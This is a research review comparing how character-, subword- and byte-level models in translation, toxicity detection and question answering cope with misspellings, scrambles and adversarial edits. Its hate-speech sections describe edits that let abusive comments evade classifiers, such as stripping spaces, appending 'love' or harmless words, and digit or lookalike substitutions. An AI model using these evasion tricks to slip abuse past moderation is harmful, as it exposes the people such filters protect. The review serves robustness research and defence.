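| Full scramble | 33.65 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
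| Keyboard typo | 32.87 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Natural errors | 25.79 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Scramble and keyboard | 32.03 | 31.58 | 31.23 | 15.59 |
| All three | 31.29 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Each kind of training helped with its own kind of error and hardly at all with the others. Training on scrambled words even lowered the score on keyboard typos, from 6.40 to 3.00. The exception was that training on full scrambles also helped with swaps, on which the model scored 33.44. Training on swaps did not help with full scrambles, on which the model scored 2.19.

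The mixture of all three had the best average in every language. In French, its average was only slightly higher than that of the mixture without natural errors (35.70 versus 35.51), and it lowered the score on clean French by more than 5 points.

The high scores after training on natural errors should be read with some caution, because the misspellings in the training and test texts came from the same list, which for German held only about 3,400. A model can learn "Trozdem" as a second spelling of "Trotzdem" just as it learns any other word. Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge that some replacements occur in both texts. They found that test text with natural errors had about the same share of unfamiliar words as clean text, while every kind of synthetic noise raised that share. The score of 34.59 therefore probably reflects how well the model handles misspellings it saw in training more than how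 well it handles new ones.

### What the charCNN's filters learned

A charCNN should be sensitive to letter order, so its success on scrambled words was surprising. Belinkov and Bisk looked to its filter weights for an explanation. If a filter gives equal weight to all six positions it covers, it adds up the letters there regardless of order. The variance of the six weights measures how far the filter is from this equal weighting.

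They calculated the variance separately for each of the 25 numbers that represent a character and averaged it over all the filters, which gave 25 averages per model. The averages were close to zero in the models trained on scrambled words, so these models had learned to do something very close to averaging the letters. The averages were much higher in the models trained on keyboard typos or natural errors, which contain letter patterns worth detecting. The averages for the model trained on the mixture were in between.

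Belinkov and Bisk suggest that different filters in this last model specialise in different kinds of error. An average over all the filters can't show whether this is right, because it would be intermediate whether the filters specialised or each one learned a compromise between the kinds of error.

The natural errors help explain why synthetic noise had prepared the models so poorly. The German sample that Belinkov and Bisk examined included phonetic spellings, wrong verb forms, and missing, added or swapped letters. None of the four noise programs added or removed letters.

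### Synthetic noise that helps with natural errors

Karpukhin and colleagues included both of those edits. During training, they left 60% of words unchanged and put one random error in each of the rest, with deletions, insertions, replacements and swaps equally likely. The natural errors appeared only in the test.

| Source language | Words misspelled in the test | Trained on clean text: clean / misspelled | Trained with synthetic noise: clean / misspelled |
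|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39.4% | 34.2 / 12.5 | 33.5 / 23.3 |
| French | 53.7% | 39.6 / 11.5 | 39.9 / 19.4 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 27.5 / 16.6 | 27.1 / 18.9 |

The training recovered half of the lost points in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech, and changed the scores on clean text by less than 1 point. Scores fell less at lower error rates, so the gains were smaller. The gain was 0.2 points with 2.4% of German words misspelled and 1.2 points with 3.3% of French words misspelled.

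This contradicts the earlier finding that synthetic noise doesn't prepare a model for natural errors. The data can't explain the difference, because both teams used TED talks and largely the same collections of errors. But the training differed in several ways:

- Karpukhin and colleagues added and deleted letters, while Belinkov and Bisk only moved or replaced them.
- They left most words intact. The earlier programs altered every word long enough to qualify.
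- They generated new errors on every pass through the training text, whereas the earlier models saw the same misspelled copy each time.
- Their model was a Transformer, and the earlier charCNN used an older recurrent design.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the kind of edit. When Karpukhin and colleagues trained German models on one kind of noise at a time, deletions raised the score on natural errors by 4.9 points, insertions by 2.5 and swaps by 1.6, while replacements lowered it by 0.5. Leaving deletions out of the full mixture removed 8.4 points of its 10.9-point gain, while leaving out swaps removed only 0.3. They suspect that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between letters, which teaches the model to rely less on exact positions. The smaller amount of noise and the fresh errors may also have mattered, but they did not test these separately.

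### Edits chosen to do damage

In 2017 Facebook's translation system rendered an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", and the mistake led to a wrongful arrest. The system had confused the word with another that differed by one character. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, cite the case as a reason to study worst-case errors as well as average ones.

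"On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation" adapted HotFlip's method of estimating which edit would most increase a model's error, and applied it to a charCNN trained on TED talks. It allowed an edit only if the result was not already a word in the vocabulary, since a model should translate "nackt" (naked) differently from "Nacht" (night).

One edit in every word ruined the translation, so choosing the edits carefully made little difference. The German model scored 4.50 after chosen replacements and 6.87 after random ones, and 5.63 after chosen deletions and 5.73 after random ones. Random swaps did slightly more harm than chosen swaps.

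Choosing edits mattered much more when the aim was to remove one particular word and leave the rest alone. Ebrahimi and colleagues judged these attempts by the ratio

BLEU(T, T′) / BLEU(T, T*),

where T is the original translation, T′ is the translation after the edits, and T* is the original with only the target word missing. An attempt succeeds if the ratio reaches a chosen threshold. A ratio near 1 means that the edits did little damage to the rest of the sentence.

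Chosen edits succeeded far more often than random ones. They also needed fewer changes to make the word disappear, counting all the cases in which it did:

| Source language | Characters changed, chosen edits | Characters changed, random edits |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 |

In one German sentence, changing "verdammt" to "öberdammt" removed a swear word from the English translation. The model repeated itself in both translations, so the rest of the sentence also changed.

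Replacing a word in the translation with a specific other word was harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues usually aimed for the word the model ranked second at that point. An altered spelling of "Psychotherapeut" produced "psychopath" instead of "therapist". When they aimed for the word ranked hundredth, the success rate was less than a tenth as high.

They also retested the training mixture of scrambles, keyboard typos and natural errors that had looked so robust. These are some of their German scores:

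| Training | Clean | Natural errors | Random edits | Chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 31.81 | 17.24 | 6.78 | 5.50 |
| Scrambles, keyboard typos and natural errors | 29.22 | 29.78 | 10.30 | 6.14 |
| Random edits | 28.27 | 20.22 | 27.35 | 10.79 |
| Clean text and chosen edits | 31.81 | 21.72 | 27.38 | 26.51 |

"Edits" here means replacements, insertions, deletions and swaps, in roughly the proportions found among natural errors. Models trained on the old mixture handled chosen edits hardly better than models with no special training. Training on chosen edits worked much better and did not reduce performance on clean German text, though it took three times as long. The model still scored only 7.75 on fully scrambled words.

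Both kinds of edit training raised the score on natural errors, by 3.0 and 4.5 points, although neither model had trained on those errors. Because this network was different from Karpukhin's, the result supports Karpukhin's finding and makes it less likely that the Transformer alone was responsible for it.

### Text from social media

When Karpukhin and colleagues tested their noise-trained model on the Reddit comments in MTNT, its score rose by only half a point when translating from French and fell by half a point when translating from English. They point out that many unusual spellings in MTNT are deliberate abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique", which random typos don't resemble. According to *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), MTNT also has fewer systematic spelling errors than Belinkov and Bisk's test texts, and more emojis and profanity.

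Rosales Núñez, Wisniewski and Seddah (2021), in *Noisy UGC Translation at the Character Level*, compared character-level and subword models on French posts. They trained all the models on the same film and television subtitles, then tested them on other subtitles, Reddit comments, and posts from Facebook, Twitter and a health forum.

| Model | Subtitles | Facebook, Twitter and forum | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
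| Transformer (subword) | 31.4 | 27.5 | 28.3 |
| Recurrent network (subword) | 28.2 | 26.1 | 28.5 |
| char2char | 26.3 | 23.8 | 25.7 |
| charCNN | 23.9 | 18.6 | 20.2 |

Both character-level models scored below both subword models on the posts, but they had also scored lower on subtitles. Between subtitles and the first set of posts, char2char lost 2.5 points, the Transformer lost 3.9, and the charCNN lost 5.3. The comparison is rough because the texts are different, but char2char seems to have been a weaker translator in general without being more sensitive to noisy writing, while the charCNN looks more sensitive.

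Rosales Núñez and colleagues labelled the unusual features in 400 of the best and worst translations. Names and inconsistent capitals caused the most trouble, and they hurt char2char more than the Transformer. Char2char turned the username "Cllaude468" into "Claudea64666" and "flappy bird" into "flappe bird", though it copied "Flappy Bird" correctly. The human translations of one set of posts contained 345 hash signs, of which the Transformer produced 105 and char2char 8. Char2char handled missing accents and stretched words such as "nuuul" somewhat better than the Transformer.

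One cause was that char2char has a fixed list of characters and maps any others, such as many emojis, to an "unknown" symbol. To isolate the effect, Rosales Núñez and colleagues trained the network to copy random strings. It scored 92.9 BLEU when it had seen all the characters in training and 54.5 when the test included new ones. An unknown character often caused errors in copying nearby characters too.

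Cutting the character-level model's vocabulary from 300 characters to 75 raised its translation score on a fresh set of Reddit comments from 20.9 to 24.0, close to the Transformer's 25.0. Characters outside the vocabulary are replaced with an unknown symbol. The smaller vocabulary probably helped because this symbol appeared more often in training, so the model learned to work around it. A byte-level model would avoid the problem because it needs no unknown symbol.

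### Characters and subwords with the same training

In *Why don't people use character-level machine translation?*, Libovický, Schmid and Fraser (2021) ran a larger comparison of subword and character-level Transformers. They trained the models on well over 100 million sentence pairs for each of two directions, English to Czech and English to German. The most successful character-level design used the same kind of input layers as char2char.

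Researchers made 20 copies of a news translation test with simulated typos and spelling errors. They scored the translations with chrF, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the character sequences in a translation match those in a human one.

| Model | Czech: clean / noisy | German: clean / noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Subword | .585 / .436 | .603 / .464 |
| Subword input, character output | .570 / .436 | .589 / .465 |
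| Character-level | .568 / .497 | .588 / .515 |

The subword model was better on clean text, but noise reduced its translation quality about twice as much as the character model's. A model with subword input and character output did no better on noisy text than the all-subword model, so the character model's robustness came from its character input. This is stronger evidence than the 2017 comparison between Nematus and the character-level systems, because these models shared their training text and most of their design.

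Robustness to misspellings was the only consistent advantage Libovický and colleagues found in character-level models. The models were no better at translating text on unfamiliar subjects, and only slightly better at German word forms. Earlier work had found them 5.6 times slower to train and 4.7 times slower to use. Of 145 descriptions of systems entered in translation competitions between 2018 and 2020, only two involved character-level models.

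These results are compatible with those for French posts. Character input helps when the main problem is a wrong, missing or extra letter, but helps much less when the text is full of names, hashtags and emojis.

### Large models

Developers have mostly kept subword input, but translation has become much more robust. Peters and Martins (2024) compared four subword systems in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* OPUS is a family of small models, each trained on one pair of languages. NLLB covers 202 languages, Tower is a language model adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

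They put errors into between 10% and 100% of the words and scored the translations with COMET, a neural network that compares a translation with the source and a human version. A straight line fitted to each set of scores gives the number of points a system would lose with an error in every word. For English to French the results were:

| System | Parameters | Clean score | Lost: swap | Lost: missing letter | Lost: doubled letter | Lost: keyboard typo |
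|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 0.2 billion | 87.7 | 71.0 | 64.3 | 47.4 | 73.4 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.1 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 3.6 | 25.1 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 2.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | not published | 88.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 8.2 |

On clean text, all four models scored within about a point of each other. With a swap in every word, OPUS lost most of its score, while GPT-3.5 lost about a twentieth of its own. In the tests by Libovický and colleagues, character-level models lost roughly half as much as subword models, whereas GPT-3.5 lost about a tenth as much as OPUS or less. The two teams used different measures, so the comparison is rough, but better training seems to have helped subword models more than switching to characters would have. GPT-3.5 did less well on Korean, losing 20.9 points to swaps when translating into English.

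Peters and Martins could not establish why some models were more robust than others. None of the open models had special training against noise. Size and the number of languages don't fully explain the difference. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters was nearly as robust as the larger version, but M2M, another multilingual model of about the same size, did almost as badly as OPUS.

The improvement also holds for real posts. Peters and Martins translated tweets both as posted and as corrected by hand. About 7% of the words in the English tweets needed correcting. Because the tweets had no human translations, another neural network estimated the quality. For English to German, the uncorrected spelling lowered the estimated score by 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5.

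A better test would use original posts with corrected versions and human translations, but Peters and Martins knew of no such collection. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) describes one, RoCS-MT, which contains 1,922 English sentences from Reddit with corrected versions and human translations into five languages.

Correcting the text before translation has become less useful. When at least half the words had errors, a neural spelling corrector improved OPUS's English-to-French translations by more than 40 COMET points, but it made GPT-3.5's slightly worse. On the Reddit comments in MTNT, both correctors that Peters and Martins tried lowered the scores of all four systems by at least a point. The comments had few spelling errors, and the correctors introduced new mistakes.

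GPT-3.5 is now an old model. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), which reviews research on misspelled and scrambled text, describes GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5, as the most robust of the models tested and close to human readers. The finding that people understand misspelled text while translation systems turn it into nonsense no longer applies to the best models.

Smaller models still lose some accuracy. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on several tasks, including translation. They generated typos with a program that imitates typing on each language's keyboard. For example, it swaps neighbouring letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. Human judges rated its typos more natural than random ones in six of the seven languages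 they assessed.

These typos lowered performance on every task, and they hurt translation into English more than translation from English. In the earlier tests, swapped letters affected Tower in the same way. This may be because language models are trained on more English than any other language, and so on more English typos. Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their finding that the models handled realistic typos better than random ones.

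## Character, subword and word detectors given the same edits

A toxicity detector only has to choose a label, whereas a translation model has to render every word of a sentence. The detector can therefore misread most of a comment and still label it correctly, as long as it recognises the words that make the comment abusive. Most laboratory tests alter words throughout the comment, so they measure how much of the evidence for a label remains after the edits.

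### Seven hate-speech classifiers

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from four earlier papers and tested them all on text altered by the same six edits. Two were character-level models that count runs of one to five characters. One was a logistic regression, which adds up a learned weight for each run, and the other was a small neural network. The other five read whole words. Three shared a design that combines convolutional and recurrent layers, one was a purely recurrent network, and one was a logistic regression.

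The character-level models learned to recognise personal attacks in comments by Wikipedia editors, while the word-level models learned from three collections of tweets. Collection A has 24,783 tweets, of which 1,430 are hateful. Collection B has 15,809, of which 5,013 are racist or sexist. Collection C has 2,435, of which 414 are hateful, mostly towards refugees and Muslims.

A program altered only the hateful texts in each test set, in one of these ways:

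- It swapped two letters inside words of four or more letters, never moving the first or last.
- It replaced letters with digits that look like them.
- It put one space at a random point inside each content word.
- It removed every space.
- It added between 10 and 50 common English words to the end.
- It added between 10 and 50 words that are common in the harmless training texts.

These are the F1 scores for the hateful class:

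| Classifier | Training text | Unaltered | Typos | Digits | Space added | Spaces removed | Common words | Harmless-class words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character, logistic regression | Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Character, neural network | Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Word, combined network | Tweets A | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
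| Word, combined network | Tweets B | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Word, combined network | Tweets C | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Word, recurrent network | Tweets B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Word, logistic regression | Tweets A, three labels | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The harmless texts stayed the same, so the number of false alarms did too. Every drop in F1 therefore comes from hateful texts that the detector newly missed. Suppose a detector with an F1 of 0.75 catches 75 of 100 hateful texts and raises 25 false alarms. If its F1 falls to 0.55, it catches about 47 of the 100. An F1 of 0.00 means it catches practically none.

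The character-level models were brittle, but they usually lost less F1 than the word-level models. With typos, they kept between 73% and 80% of their original F1, compared with 33% to 72% for the word-level models. The difference was much larger with digits, where the character-level models kept about 80% and no word-level model kept more than 27%. Digits probably hurt the word-level models more because they also changed short words, which the typo program skipped.

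### What spaces do to each kind of model

Adding one space to each word did not harm the character-level models, but removing the spaces between words lowered their F1 by about a quarter. The number of character runs that each edit destroys does not explain the difference. With a space at each end, "idiot" contains 25 runs of one to five characters, 10 of which include a space.

| Edit | Runs kept, out of 25 | Runs with a space kept, out of 10 |
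|---|---|---|
| Space added ("id iot") | 16 | 7 |
| Letters swapped ("idoit") | 11 | 5 |
| Spaces removed | 15 | 0 |

Adding a space and removing all spaces leave almost the same number of runs. But removing them destroys every run that marks where a word begins or ends, and Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that these runs may be especially useful for classification. For example, "hell" with a space before it can't come from "shell".

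They also removed all spaces from both the training and the test texts. The two character-level models then scored 0.74 and 0.72, close to the original 0.75, and neither space edit could affect them, because the text is the same once all spaces are stripped. The models can therefore perform almost as well without word boundaries if they are trained without them. The drop to 0.54 and 0.56 seems to come more from the mismatch between training text with spaces and test text without them than from lost information.

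Word-level models have no such remedy. Without spaces, a whole tweet becomes one word outside the model's vocabulary, which the model represents as a single "unknown" symbol. Every tweet then becomes the same input and gets the same label. All five classifiers labeled every tweet "not hateful", but a classifier that had learned to associate the symbol with hate would have flagged them all.

Another test shows how a classifier can learn to associate unknown words with harmless text. The network trained on collection C correctly classified 89% of a set of offensive but not hateful tweets as not hateful, compared with at most 40% for the other two-class models. Its score was high because its vocabulary was so small that more than 40% of the words in an average tweet were represented as "unknown", a symbol it had learned to associate with harmless text, and not because it was better at telling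 rudeness from hatred. Misspelling an insult therefore makes this kind of classifier more likely to label the text harmless.

### Why harmless words help a hateful comment

The character-level models had their lowest scores when the program left the hateful words unchanged and added harmless ones. These classifiers combine evidence from the whole text. Suppose an insult adds 3 to a total, each ordinary word subtracts 0.1, and the detector converts the total t to a score of 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). An insult among 10 ordinary words gives a total of 2 and a score of 0.88. With 30 more ordinary words, the total is −1 and the score is 0.27.

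A human reader would still call the longer comment hateful. Gröndahl and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of classification, which depends on how prevalent each kind of evidence is, even though any hateful material makes a text hateful. Character models have the same weakness as word models. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest revisiting older keyword methods, which ignore the rest of the text but are vulnerable to misspellings.

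The added words hardly affected the word-level logistic regression. It had three labels (hateful, offensive and neither), and more than three-quarters of its training tweets were offensive. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute its resistance to this imbalance, since common English words are not a sign of offensive language. That may be part of the reason, but a neural network trained on the same tweets, with the offensive and ordinary ones merged into one class, fell from 0.43 to 0.04. The labels and the model's design must have mattered too.

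The paper takes its title from a combined edit that removes the spaces and adds the word "love". This edit reduced the scores of all the word-level models to 0.01 or less and those of the character-level models to 0.52 and 0.55. The character-level scores are only 0.01 or 0.02 lower than after removing the spaces alone.

### Wikipedia comments and tweets

Gröndahl and colleagues conclude that character-level models are the most effective protection against their edits. However, both of their character-level models were trained on Wikipedia comments and all five word-level models on tweets, so either the training data or the model type could explain the results. The Wikipedia comments are also longer, with a median of 42 words compared with 18 to 21 for the tweets, and a longer text probably retains more evidence after the same edit.

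The three networks that shared a design show how much the training text can matter. With a space added to each word, the network trained on collection B scored 0.43, compared with 0.08 for C and 0.04 for A. With common words added, the scores were 0.64, 0.18 and 0.04, in the same order. These gaps are about as large as many of those between character-level and word-level models.

The network's design also affected the results. Of the two networks trained on collection B, the recurrent one did better than the combined one with typos (0.40 against 0.27) but much worse with added common words (0.27 against 0.64).

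On unaltered text, the choice of model made little difference. Gröndahl and colleagues trained four designs, two character-level and two word-level, on each collection. On collection B, for example, the F1 averaged over both classes was between 0.78 and 0.83 for all four. But they tried the edits only on the original pairings of model and training text. Testing a character-level model trained on tweets, or a word-level model trained on Wikipedia comments, would have helped to separate the effect of the model from that of the training text.

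Any model that finds words by looking for spaces would treat a text without spaces as a single word outside its vocabulary, so the collapse on these texts can be explained without the missing comparison. The input unit probably also explains part of the difference for typos, digits and added spaces, but the experiment can't show how much.

### A subword detector and ten kinds of edit

None of the seven classifiers used subwords, which are now the usual input. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) tested RoBERTa, a subword model closely related to BERT, on toxic comments from a Jigsaw competition and on two other language tasks. Their benchmark, Zéroe, contains ten kinds of edit. They expected that people could read through all of them, except perhaps fully scrambled words. The others include keyboard typos, natural errors from Wikipedia, missing vowels, missing last letters, joined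 words, phonetic spellings, inserted symbols and lookalike characters.

A program altered 20%, 50% or 80% of the words. At the highest rate, inserted symbols lowered the toxicity detector's AUC-ROC by about 30%, which would take it from 0.93 to about 0.65. Lookalike characters did even more damage. Removing vowels lowered AUC-ROC by about 15%, and phonetic spellings lowered it by no more than 10%. Keyboard typos and natural errors ranked seventh and eighth in harm. Eger and Benz suggest that such errors did less damage here than in the other two tasks because the toxic comments used for training already contained many of them.

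Joining words was also among the mildest edits. RoBERTa can often split a joined string into familiar word pieces, whereas a word-level model treats the whole string as a word outside its vocabulary. However, the program joined only some neighbouring words, so the test was easier than one with every space removed.

Inserted symbols and unusual characters also make RoBERTa split the text into more units. The model accepts only a limited number of units, so it may never read the end of a heavily altered comment and could miss an insult there, even one spelled correctly.

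The ranking reflects how much the text was edited as well as how it was edited. In a chosen word, the program removes only one letter from the end but may insert several symbols. Eger and Benz found a roughly linear relationship between the damage and the edit distance between the original and altered texts. They tested no character-level model, so their results show that a subword detector is brittle but not whether it is more brittle than a character-level one.

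### Jigsaw's byte-level detector

Lees and colleagues made that comparison when they developed the byte-level model for Perspective API. To learn how to group bytes, the detector divides the text into blocks of one byte, then separately into blocks of two, three and four, so every position belongs to one block of each size. For each block, it pools the embeddings of the bytes into a single embedding X and computes a score p by multiplying X by learned weights. At position i, the weight of the block of size b is

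P(b,i) = e^(p(b,i)) / [e^(p(1,i)) + e^(p(2,i)) + e^(p(3,i)) + e^(p(4,i))],

and the position's new embedding is the weighted sum

P(1,i)·X(1,i) + P(2,i)·X(2,i) + P(3,i)·X(3,i) + P(4,i)·X(4,i).

Suppose a text begins with "idiiot". The "o" belongs to the blocks "o", "ot", "iot" and a four-byte block made of "ot" and the next two bytes. If these blocks score 0, 1, 2 and 0, their weights are 0.08, 0.22, 0.61 and 0.08. The new embedding for "o" comes mostly from "iot", which also occurs in the correct spelling.

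Replacing one byte changes only one block of each size, but inserting one shifts all the later bytes into different blocks. In the correctly spelled "idiot", the "o" falls in the blocks "io" and "idio" instead. To reduce such effects, the network first runs a convolution that mixes each byte's embedding with those of its neighbours, so some information crosses block boundaries.

Lees and colleagues tested the detector on Civil Comments, a collection of English comments labelled for toxicity. They listed substitutes for each letter, including digits, symbols and short strings, and a program replaced each letter with a given probability, from 0% to 50% in steps of 10 points. Vowels could also be replaced with asterisks or deleted. At a rate of 10%, about 59% of five-letter words stay intact. This falls to 17% at a rate of 30% and 3% at 50%, so text in the upper half of the range is very heavily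 disguised.

The byte-level model had 102 million parameters and was compared with the existing Perspective model and two larger subword models. One was a multilingual BERT with 235 million parameters, which Jigsaw had pretrained on online comments using a vocabulary of 200,000 word pieces built from those comments. The other was mT5-small, a general multilingual model with 148 million parameters. None of the models was trained specifically on the substitutions.

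All four models scored about the same on unaltered comments. The byte-level model did best at every nonzero edit rate, but its AUC-ROC still fell as the rate rose.

Lees and colleagues trained the byte-level and subword detectors on the same labelled comments, so this comparison is better evidence for the effect of the input unit than the one between tweets and Wikipedia comments. However, the byte-level model was pretrained on both web pages and billions of online comments, whereas mT5 was pretrained only on web pages. Pretraining on comments can't fully explain the byte-level model's better results, because the multilingual BERT was also pretrained on comments and still did worse.

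Results on the other tests were mixed. After further training on hateful messages that use emojis, the byte-level model scored an F1 of 92.8, against 89.6 for mT5-small and 90.5 for a version of mT5 with 278 million parameters. On covert toxicity, such as a veiled insult in ordinary spelling, the small byte-level model and the larger mT5 were almost equal, with AUC-ROC scores of 0.604 and 0.607. On hateful tweets, without further training, the larger mT5 scored 57.7 and the larger byte-level model 55.1. The byte-level models had an advantage on unusual characters but not on unfamiliar text in general, much as in translation.

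The substitutions were artificial, and the people who ran the test had also built the winning model. The result had little immediate effect on English moderation because the December 2021 launch was for ten other languages and left the English service unchanged. Developers could get English scores from the new model only through an experimental setting.

### Models that differ only in how they split text

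Finished detectors nearly always differ in several ways at once. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, removed most of these differences by training 14 language models of about a billion parameters with different tokenizers but the same design, data sources and number of training steps. Any token that two models shared started with the same embedding in both. One model used ByT5's byte-level input, and the other 13 used various lists of word pieces.

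The test began with simple questions, such as the capital of France, which most of the models could answer. Native speakers then wrote altered versions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. The task is not toxicity detection, but it shows how the same model copes with the same misspelling when only the input unit changes. These are some of the results for English, with the damage given as the share of originally correct answers that a model lost:

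| Tokenizer | Correct, unaltered | Lost: spelling errors | Lost: typos and other noise | Lost: repeated letters | Lost: lookalike letters | Lost: decorative characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 90% | 6% | 14% | 11% | 6% | 53% |
| TokenMonster | 88% | 10% | 10% | 22% | 9% | 51% |
| XGLM | 95% | 13% | 12% | 8% | 3% | 11% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 8% | 14% | 28% | 13% | 53% |
| Llama-3.2 | 100% | 14% | 15% | 27% | 12% | 59% |
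| Average of all 14 | 95% | 14% | 15% | 21% | 11% | 53% |

The byte-level model, ByT5, lost the least to English spelling errors and was second best with repeated letters, but three subword models lost less to typos and other English noise. Across all alterations, including some unrelated to spelling, the most robust tokenizer was TokenMonster, which uses 32,000 word pieces learned only from English. It lost 17% on average, while ByT5 lost 22%, the same as three subword tokenizers.

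TokenMonster looks ahead before it splits a text and limits how many ways it can split the same word. Many tokenizers, for example, have separate units for "hello" with and without a space before it, but TokenMonster treats them alike. Altıntaş and colleagues think this consistency explains its robustness, though they didn't test the idea separately. If they are right, a subword model can gain some of the robustness of a character-level one without the longer sequences.

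XGLM's tokenizer converts decorative characters, such as letters in circles, to their ordinary equivalents before it splits the text, which explains the model's result with them. Reading bytes did not help with these characters, because a decorative letter and an ordinary one consist of different bytes.

The relative losses also favor models that start with lower accuracy. The byte-level model got 90% of the unaltered English questions right, so a loss of 6% leaves it with about 85% on misspelled ones. The model with GPT-2's tokenizer lost 8% but started at 95%, which leaves about 87%. The byte-level model may have started lower because it trained on less text. Every model processed 100 billion units, and a byte is much smaller than a word piece, so the byte-level model trained on 100 gigabytes of text while the others trained on between 216 and 477. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained four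 models on equal amounts of text, the pattern of robustness stayed the same.

They conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than model size. With the Llama tokenizer, the average loss was 26% at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 22% at 7 billion. Models of different sizes did differ on typos and similar noise, which fits the translation results, where much larger subword systems coped far better with misspellings.

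### Korean letters, syllables and word pieces

Korean allows a finer comparison because its writing system groups letters into syllable blocks. The block 한 ("han") contains the letters ㅎ, ㅏ and ㄴ, but computers usually store it as one character. A model can therefore read letters, blocks or word pieces made of several blocks.

In *KOMBO*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) trained BERT models with each kind of input on the same 6.2 gigabytes of Korean text. They also built KOMBO, a model that reads letters and combines them in the order people write them. It adds the embeddings of the first consonant and the vowel, then merges the result with the final consonant to get one embedding per block. The rest of the network is an ordinary BERT.

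They added typos at several rates and asked the models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. These are the accuracies without typos and at the highest rate, 40%:

| Input | Clean | Letter added | Wrong letter | Letters swapped | Letter missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 64.7% | 60.5% | 61.4% | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Syllable blocks | 72.6% | 66.9% | 64.6% | 54.8% | 54.7% |
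| Word pieces | 73.3% | 63.4% | 61.8% | 54.8% | 55.5% |
| Word pieces that respect grammar | 73.8% | 64.6% | 62.1% | 54.4% | 54.9% |
| KOMBO (letters combined into blocks) | 73.8% | 67.7% | 68.1% | 54.5% | 54.9% |

KOMBO and the better of the two subword models had the same accuracy on clean text and the same number of parameters, about 110 million. KOMBO scored 6 points higher on text with wrong letters, but the two were practically equal on text with swapped or missing letters. Kim and colleagues consider the wrong-letter test the most realistic, citing earlier research on errors in Korean search queries.

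On another task, judging how similar two sentences are, the subword model was clearly better with some edits. Scores on this task measure how well a model's ranking agrees with human ratings, with 100 as a perfect match. At a typo rate of 20%, the subword model scored 57.2 with swapped letters, compared with 52.3 for KOMBO and 49.9 for the model that reads blocks. It also beat KOMBO with missing letters, 57.1 to 52.5, but KOMBO did better with added letters, 73.1 to 66.1. Kim and colleagues don't explain why the order reverses.

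Added letters lowered the plain letter model's accuracy by only 4 points, the smallest drop of the five models, but the model started so low that it was still the least accurate.

KOMBO also detected offensive Korean comments best, with an F1 of 81.6 on one collection, against 79.9 for the better subword model and 77.4 for the plain letter model. Kim and colleagues call this robustness to offensive language. But the program added no typos to these comments, so the result is little evidence of how well KOMBO detects disguised insults.

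### What training on altered text restores

If the input unit were all that mattered, training on misspelled text would help little. Gröndahl and colleagues tested this by adding an altered copy of every training text, with its correct label. The table gives the F1 that the models lost compared with unaltered text, where a minus sign means a gain:

| Edit | Two character-level models: before | After training | Five word-level models: before | After training |
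|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Digits | 0.14 to 0.16 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.43 to 0.67 | −0.07 to 0.10 |
| Space added | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.28 to 0.61 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Spaces removed | 0.19 to 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.00 | 0.43 to 0.76 | 0.43 to 0.76 |
| Common words added | 0.25 to 0.27 | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.51 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Harmless-class words added | 0.27 to 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 0.01 to 0.20 |

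Training worked especially well for digits because the program always replaced a letter with the same digit, so the models had to learn only one new spelling of each word. Typos and added spaces can produce many versions of a word, and the altered copy contains only some of them. Training on added spaces made character-level models slightly worse, since those spaces had not been a problem for them.

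A spell checker was less reliable. It raised both character-level models to 0.68 on texts with typos, compared with 0.71 after training. It worked well for the two word-level networks trained on collection B, which reached 0.67 and 0.68, but raised the network trained on collection C only from 0.23 to 0.43.

Subword models can also recover much of what they lose. Lees and colleagues trained their byte-level detector and mT5-small, a subword model, on comments with 30% of letters replaced. The byte-level detector fully recovered, reaching an AUC-ROC of 86.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. mT5-small reached 84.5, about 2 points below its score on unaltered comments.

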